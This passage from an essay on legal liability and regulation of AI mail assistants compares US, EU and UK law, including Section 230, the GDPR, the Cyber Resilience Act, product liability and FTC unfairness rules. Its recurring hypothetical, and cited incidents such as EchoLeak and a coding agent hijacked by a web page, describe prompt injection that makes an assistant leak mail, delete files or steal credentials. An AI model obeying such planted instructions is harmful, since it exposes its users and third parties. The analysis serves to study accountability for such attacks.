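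AI features may also weaken the defence, because the firm's own model produces some of the content. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* compares two rulings Judge Seeborg made on the same day. He held that Section 230 protected Meta's neutral tools for targeting advertisements, but he refused to dismiss on that ground a case alleging that Meta's generative AI had "developed the ultimate content of the fraudulent ads". *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) describes a ruling that let a negligence claim over scam advertisements proceed. By the same logic, an email that Postbox's assistant composes and sends is at least partly Postbox's own content.

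Section 230 also does not always block claims that a firm broke its promises. The New Hampshire Supreme Court suggested as much in 2020, in a case brought by a café whose Instagram account had disappeared. Techdirt's *New Hampshire Supreme Court Issues Very Weird Ruling Regarding Section 230* (2020) objected that this would let ordinary terms of service override the law's protection. Law Commentary's *Social Media Publisher’s Immunity Voided by Contract* discusses a later case about scam advertisements, in which the Ninth Circuit let users sue over Meta's promise to combat harmful conduct. The reported arguments in *Isgur* have also been about Meta's promises rather than Section 230.

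In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *CA v. Meta* (2026) that a firm that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 can't appeal immediately. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that small services will now have to fight long and costly lawsuits even when the law protects them. That is a serious concern for a small forum facing a libel claim, but the ruling also removes one way for a large company to delay a case brought by hacked account holders.

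### How English courts differ

England has no equivalent of Section 230 or of the American standing rule for this kind of claim, but exposed users have similar trouble proving damage. In Lloyd v Google (2021), Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, alleging that Google had secretly tracked their browsing in 2011 and 2012. He sought the same sum for each user without proving what had happened to any individual. His side had suggested £750 each, which would have totalled about £3 billion.

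The UK Supreme Court rejected the claim. Under the data protection statute then in force, people could get compensation for damage or distress that a breach caused, but not for the breach alone. Lloyd could have first asked the court to declare that Google broke the law, leaving individuals to claim compensation afterwards. But few investors would fund a first stage that produces no money. Like Wise in *Thele*, the judges wanted to know what had happened to a particular person's data.

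English negligence law may offer users even less than American law. In Warren v DSG Retail (2021), hackers had stolen a customer's details from an electronics retailer. The High Court struck out his negligence claim because data protection law already covered the retailer's duty and because distress alone is not damage in negligence. He could continue only with his claim under the data protection statute.

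Claims under the statute can succeed on modest harm. In Farley v Paymaster (2025), a pension administrator had sent police officers' pension statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers didn't have to prove anyone had opened the envelopes, and that a well-founded fear of misuse could be enough. Ben might do better under this approach than in an American negligence case. English consumers also have more protection from one-sided terms. For example, an arbitration clause is automatically unfair if the consumer's claim is for £5,000 or less.

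### Trivial claims or missing remedies?

The best argument for these rules concerns the 99,980,000 account holders who come to no harm, each of whom faced an expected loss of 6 cents. If they could all claim damages, courts would spend years estimating a risk that nobody has measured, lawyers would take much of the money, and the firm might have to pay again when the people who were harmed sued. Firms would also have a strong reason to hide any flaw they had fixed, because announcing it would invite a claim from everyone exposed. It seems better to wait and compensate the people who lose something.

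That argument depends on users being able to recover their losses. Suppose the firm leaves out the $1 million address check, and 20,000 people lose $300 each. Few will pay a lawyer to recover $300. If one in a hundred sues and wins in full, the firm pays $60,000. With the check, only 2,000 people would lose money, and the firm would pay them $6,000 in total, plus $1 million for the check. Leaving out the check therefore saves the firm $946,000 a year and costs users an extra $5.4 million in losses. A $100 cap would make the firm's saving slightly larger.

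A class action could fix this by combining the claims, and courts sometimes allow one. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that a federal judge let four groups of Facebook users sue together over the alleged collection of their health information. Their claims had enough in common because they concerned the same tracking tools. Victims of a single broken address check also have a lot in common, but victims of prompt injection have less, since attackers may have used different messages to steal different things from each of them.

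The standing rule therefore seems reasonable when unharmed users want damages. Caps and class-action bans are much harder to defend as filters for trivial claims, because they also stop people with real losses, such as $300, that matter to them even if the firm considers them trivial.

A court could grant an injunction without putting a money value on the risk, ordering the firm to add the address check before anyone was harmed. The argument for allowing such a claim is strongest when users cannot turn the feature off. But someone has to know about the flaw to bring the claim, and between March and May 2026 the only outsiders reported to have noticed Meta's flaw were people discussing how to exploit it.

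## What do statutes and regulators require?

The users who sued over Gemini had to show that Google had done something to their own mail, but a regulator can usually act without first finding an injured person. It can demand a firm's records and seek changes that protect everyone, although it may lack the staff or the will to do so.

Legislators can require a firm to ask users before turning a feature on, to design the feature safely, or to compensate people who are harmed. The table shows which of these each law requires for a feature like Postbox's assistant, as of early December 2026.

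| Law | In force? | Must the firm ask first? | Must the design be safe? | Do victims get paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Since 2018 | Sometimes | Yes, in proportion to the risk | Yes, even for justified fear |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Reporting since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | No | Yes, for installed software and the servers it needs | No |
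| Product Liability Directive (EU) | For products launched from 9 December 2026 | No | Only through the threat of having to pay | Yes, but not for a data leak alone |
| AI Act (EU) | Partly | No | Mainly for high-risk systems and the most capable models | No |
| Federal Trade Commission Act (US) | Yes | Not as a general rule | Yes, if carelessness would injure consumers unfairly | Rarely |
| Colorado's new AI law (US) | From January 2027 | No | No | No |
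| Data protection and consumer law (UK) | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | Yes, within limits |

### Data protection by default

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on information about identifiable people, protects both Ben's test results and Ana's bank statements. Article 32 requires firms to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost, and to test their safeguards regularly. It doesn't list safeguards for a mail assistant. Postbox would struggle to defend doing nothing, but it could choose to require a click before sending, block new recipients or find something better.

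Article 25 requires data protection by default, which means that unless the user chooses otherwise, a firm may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. An assistant that summarises this morning's mail doesn't need twelve years of bank statements. But the firm describes the purpose, which weakens the rule. If Postbox described it as "help with everything in your mailbox", Article 25 would restrict the assistant much less, though a regulator could object that this purpose is not specific enough.

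Neither article requires an AI feature to start switched off. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, but consent is only one of six. A firm can instead rely on its "legitimate interests" if people's own interests don't outweigh them. The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law on the confidentiality of messages, comes closer because it generally forbids intercepting or monitoring messages without the consent of the users concerned, who might include Ben. In 2021 the EU passed a temporary exception so that firms could scan messages for child abuse images, which suggests that the rule covers automated reading. But lawyers can argue over whether the rule still protects a message that has reached the recipient's mailbox.

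These laws may already affect default settings. In late 2025, Google's help pages said Gmail's smart features were off by default in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland and Japan. The American lawsuit over Gemini alleged that Google had turned the same setting on for everyone.

Regulators have used Article 25 against a feature that exposed people who never used it. In December 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €251 million over Facebook's 2018 "View As" breach, including €240 million for breaking Article 25. In an American lawsuit over the same breach, Stephen Adkins could not claim damages for the risk of identity theft.

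European victims can also claim compensation themselves. In 2023 the EU's highest court considered a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that exposed data on more than six million people. It held that the organisation has to prove its security was appropriate, although a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that it wasn't. The organisation is not excused merely because criminals carried out the attack. The court also held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Ana would not have to work out what Postbox did wrong, and Ben could claim without having lost any money. They would still have to show that the breach caused their fear, and the payment might be small.

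### Security before release

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the main ones, including that products have a "secure by default configuration" and no "known exploitable vulnerabilities" at release.

A secure-by-default requirement would allow a mail app to arrive with its assistant running, provided that this setting is secure. The setting seems hard to call secure if the assistant takes instructions from strangers and can email anyone without a click from the user. Postbox might comply most easily by leaving the send tool off until the user turns it on.

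It is less clear how the ban on known vulnerabilities applies to prompt injection. The ban seems more likely to cover particular, demonstrated attacks than models' general weakness to such attacks, because the requirement depends on the maker's assessment of the risks. A firm would then have to fix a flaw like EchoLeak before release but could sell a product in which researchers will probably find another. If the general weakness counted, firms could hardly sell agents in the EU.

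The law firm CMS says the Act applies in full from 11 December 2027. The duty to report incidents began on 11 September 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission’s new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act*. Since then, firms have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product the Act covers. This duty would not have shortened the 44 days before Meta discovered the breach, even if it had applied to Meta's tool in the spring, because the 24 hours start only when the firm knows.

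The Act covers only some online services. Another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, explains that under guidance the European Commission published in July 2026, the Act covers an app people install on a phone, but not a web application they use only through a browser, unless that application supports a covered product. The Act would therefore cover Ana's phone app, but might not cover the same mailbox in her browser.

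The Act also covers a firm's servers if the firm designed the software on them and the product needs that software to perform one of its functions. The European Union gives the example of a phone app that needs access to the maker's database. If Postbox's phone app relies on the company's servers to run the assistant, those servers probably have to meet the Act's requirements too. People who use Postbox in a browser would then benefit if the same servers handled their mail.

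Meta's reset tool would be a harder case. The guidance excludes a firm's internal systems, such as those for managing customer relationships, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The tool looks more like part of the product, because people reached it through the Instagram app and the app offers password resets, but Meta might describe account recovery as an internal system. Medium-sized and larger providers of cloud services also have security duties under a separate EU directive, NIS2, whether or not this Act covers them.

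### When a defective product causes harm

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), doesn't require a victim to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which had left products launched on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. National legislatures have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into their own law.

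Software counts as a product even when people only use it online, according to the recitals (introductory notes) in the adopted text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Postbox would therefore be the manufacturer of its assistant. A mail service that launched years ago falls under the old rules at first, but a big enough update makes it a new product on the day of the update. To count as big enough, unless product safety rules set another threshold, the update must change what the product does in a way its maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and must create or increase a danger. Adding an assistant that can send and delete mail could well qualify.

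Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property, and for the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. It does not cover a leak, a loss of privacy or a purely financial loss by itself. Ana would therefore have no claim under the directive if a planted instruction made the assistant email her bank statements to a stranger, but she would have one if it made the assistant delete her family photographs. She might not get much, because the directive mainly covers material losses, such as the cost of recovering the files, and she has no such loss if she can restore them free from a backup. Payment for their sentimental value would depend on national law.

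A leak can still lead to a covered harm. Suppose a planted instruction makes Ana's assistant reveal a friend's new address, and the friend's violent former partner uses it to find and injure her. The friend could claim for her injuries if she could prove that the assistant's defect caused them, even though she never had a Postbox account.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective. A warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, so Postbox couldn't avoid liability by telling Ana that the assistant might follow strangers' instructions. The directive generally allows a firm to argue that nobody could have discovered the danger, but Postbox would struggle to do so because prompt injection is public knowledge.

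Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to hand over relevant records, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court must also presume a defect after an "obvious malfunction", which would seem to cover an AI feature that empties a user's mailbox when asked for a summary. The firm can try to rebut either presumption.

Under European Union law, an attacker's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the firm owes, and this rule specifically covers attackers who exploit a security flaw. Postbox would owe Ana full compensation, even if a jury in an ordinary negligence case might have assigned most of the loss to the thief. If the model was also defective, she could claim the full amount from its developer instead. A court may reduce her compensation if she was careless, for example by failing to install a security update. Postbox can't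 cap its liability in its terms of service, whereas Facebook's American terms set a $100 limit.

The directive removes most of the obstacles that victims face under negligence law, but only for the losses it covers. It does not cover the loss that people probably fear most from a mail assistant, which is a stranger reading their mail. Europeans have to rely on the GDPR for that.

### Who is a "deployer" under the AI Act?

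The EU's AI Act calls a firm that supplies an AI system under its own name a "provider". A "deployer" is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Postbox is the provider of its assistant, and Ana's employer is the deployer if it turns the assistant on for staff. Ana is neither when she uses it for private mail. Meta was probably both for its support tool, since it built the tool and used it to serve its own customers.

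Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk ones, such as those meant for deciding who gets a job or a place at a school. A mail assistant isn't on the list. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that, under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. An exclusion in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if other materials suggested that people could use the assistant to rank job applicants.

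Even for high-risk systems, the requirements on security and risk management will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Lawmakers delayed them in June 2026.

Gardhouse and colleagues identify hijacking as one of two ways criminals can misuse agents. They cite a web page whose hidden instructions made Google's Antigravity coding agent steal a user's credentials and code. They find that relatively little of the Act deals with misuse. The Act's strictest rules on misuse apply to developers of the most capable models, who must look for "systemic" risks, such as help with making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. Other firms face general robustness and cybersecurity duties that were written with conventional products in mind.

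The theft of Ana's statements fits badly into this scheme because it is too small to be a systemic risk and her assistant is probably not high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model developers have far more power than deployers to prevent misuse, because developers control what the model can do and who gets access to it. Their argument is convincing when a criminal uses an agent to attack others, but less so for hijacking, where the harm depends heavily on which tools the agent has, and Postbox chose those tools.

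Gardhouse and colleagues note that tool access and permissions affect how well an agent performs, and they worry that the Act requires little of deployers, even for high-risk systems. For deployers in the Act's sense, such as Ana's employer, the duties relevant to performance are to monitor the system and keep its logs. The Act also requires firms to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. An Instagram user would learn from this that the support agent was a machine, but the requirement wouldn't give the account's owner any say in what the agent did.

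### The American test of unfairness

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair business practices. Under the test that Congress wrote into the law in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Because a likely injury is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. It has said since 1980 that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so it could treat a 6-cent risk to each of 100 million accounts as one $6 million injury.

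*FTC v. Wyndham* (2015) is the leading case on security. Hackers broke into the hotel company's computers three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. According to the FTC, Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls properly. Wyndham replied that it was a victim too, and that if the FTC could police computer security, it could also sue supermarkets for not sweeping up banana peels. The appeals court rejected this comparison, reasoning that a supermarket whose unswept floors made 619,000 customers fall would hardly deserve immunity.

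In FTC v. Wyndham, the court held that the FTC can treat poor security as unfair, and that a firm can be liable for harm it should have foreseen even if criminals caused it. The test for unfairness weighs costs against benefits, much like the Hand formula. The court didn't decide whether Wyndham's security had been unfair, because it was ruling only on the company's request to dismiss the case before trial. Wyndham later settled, agreeing to improve its security but paying no fine.

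A feature that users can't turn off should meet the second part of the test fairly easily. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a website let anyone create a cheque drawn on a bank account without properly proving that the account was theirs. Fraudsters used it to take money from people who had never dealt with the site, and an appeals court agreed that the site's conduct was unfair. Meta's support tool had much the same fault.

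American courts have said that people can reasonably avoid an injury only if they have a reason to expect it and a way to prevent it. Meta could argue that two-factor authentication gave Instagram account owners a way to prevent the harm, but they had no reason to expect it. The benefits of faster support are also a weak defense, because Meta could have provided most of them with a working address check in place.

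With a default-on feature, more depends on what users know. If Postbox emails Ana a notice that she never opens, she can turn the feature off but has no reason to look for the switch. If she sees a plain question at login and answers yes, the FTC would have trouble arguing that she couldn't have avoided the harm. Her consent wouldn't help Postbox with Ben, who is in the same position as the account holders in *Neovi*.

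The FTC has treated default settings as unfair in cases that had nothing to do with AI. In 2011 it sued FrostWire over a phone app that by default shared users' existing photos and documents with strangers. In 2022 it objected to Epic Games leaving live voice and text chat on by default for children and teenagers in Fortnite. Epic had added an off switch, but the FTC said it was hard to find. Both companies settled and agreed to change their defaults. Settlements don't bind other firms, but these show that the FTC doesn't consider an off switch enough on its own.

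The FTC is less useful to people who have already lost money, because in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way of getting refunds for them. Users also depend on the agency choosing to bring a case. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

### What the states add

Every American state has a law against deceptive business practices, and most of these laws also cover unfair ones. State attorneys general enforce these laws, many of which also let consumers sue. Montana's investigation of Muse is an example of states acting together on an AI agent.

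California goes further for some kinds of information. If poor security lets a thief take a resident's unencrypted medical details, the victim can claim a fixed sum of roughly $100 to $800 without proving a financial loss. A firm can't remove this right in its terms of service. If Ben lived in California, he could probably claim for his stolen test results, and few other American laws would entitle him to money. The law would help most Instagram victims less, because it doesn't cover a date of birth or an ordinary private message.

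The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care. This duty covered only algorithmic discrimination, such as when a hiring system treats one race worse than another. Even at its strongest, the law would not have required Postbox to protect Ana's mailbox from hackers.

Colorado is repealing that duty. The governor signed a replacement law on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* says the legislature acted after critics complained that the old duties would stifle innovation. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repeals the old provisions and puts no general duty of care in their place. Firms must instead give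 notices, keep records and, where commercially reasonable, offer human review when AI affects important decisions about matters like jobs, loans and housing. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The new law does little for people exposed to attack. Its definition of an important decision excludes customer-service triage and identity-verification technology, so the law would probably not cover a tool like Meta's. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, enough for two-fifths of a full-time post. Colorado's existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws still apply, and complying with the new law is no defence to claims under them.

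### British rules

After leaving the EU, the UK kept the GDPR's rules on security and on data protection by default. In June 2025 its Information Commissioner fined the genetic testing company 23andMe £2.31 million. Hackers had logged in to customers' accounts with passwords stolen from other websites, then used a feature for finding relatives to collect information about many other people. The Commissioner faulted the company for, among other things, not requiring a second login step. By that reasoning, Meta could not easily blame Instagram account owners for leaving off a protection it had made optional.

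Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a firm whose digital content damages a customer's device or other digital content must repair the damage or pay compensation if reasonable care would have prevented it. That would help Ana if the assistant deleted her photographs, but not if it leaked her bank statements. It would not help Ben, who has no contract. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair commercial practices without first going to court. These practices can include leaving out information that customers need for a decision, which might cover adding an agent without properly telling them.

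### Has anyone enforced the law over an AI default?

As of early December 2026, no regulator or court appeared to have published a decision based on an AI feature's default setting. In the closest case, Ireland's data protection regulator took the social network X to court in August 2024 for using Europeans' posts to train its Grok model. X had started in May but did not offer a way to opt out until July. X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected from Europeans between May and August, so the court never ruled on whether an opt-out would have been enough.

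In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry into Meta for adding its AI assistant to WhatsApp without users asking for it. The case comes closer to Ana's complaint, but competition law protects her choice between rival assistants, not the security of her messages.

The lack of decisions doesn't mean that regulators approve of these defaults. Ireland took six years to fine Meta for the "View As" breach, and most of these AI rollouts are less than two years old. For now, though, a firm deciding whether to turn on an assistant for everyone has no ruling that shows what is allowed.

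### Do detailed rules date quickly and favour large firms?

Critics of slow regulation can point to the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots like ChatGPT, and its main rules for high-risk systems will now take effect more than six years after that proposal. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act suits conventional AI better than agents.

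Rules can also cost small firms more per account. If paperwork and audits cost any firm $500,000 a year, a service with 100 million accounts pays half a cent per account, while one with 50,000 accounts pays $10. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that in the week after the GDPR took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising, where regulators were most active.

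However, most of the duties that matter for Postbox are broad standards rather than detailed rules. Article 32 requires security "appropriate to the risk", which demands more in 2026 than it did in 2018 without any need for amendment. The safety that the public is entitled to expect has risen in the same way. A small firm whose assistant only drafts replies can also meet such a standard more cheaply than a large one whose assistant acts for millions of people.

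General standards can leave firms unsure what they have to do. In 2018 an American appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what that meant. Vague standards may also favour large firms, which can pay lawyers to interpret them.

Legislators could combine a general duty with a few specific rules for dangers that engineers already know how to prevent. Since April 2024 the UK has banned makers of connected devices from giving every device the same default password. A similar rule for account recovery might forbid sending a reset link to an address the owner has never confirmed. A start-up could comply in an afternoon, and the rule wouldn't go out of date when the model changed. Colorado did roughly the opposite when it removed a general duty of care, which could have adapted to new technology, and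 kept requirements for notices and records, the kind of rule critics say burdens small firms most.
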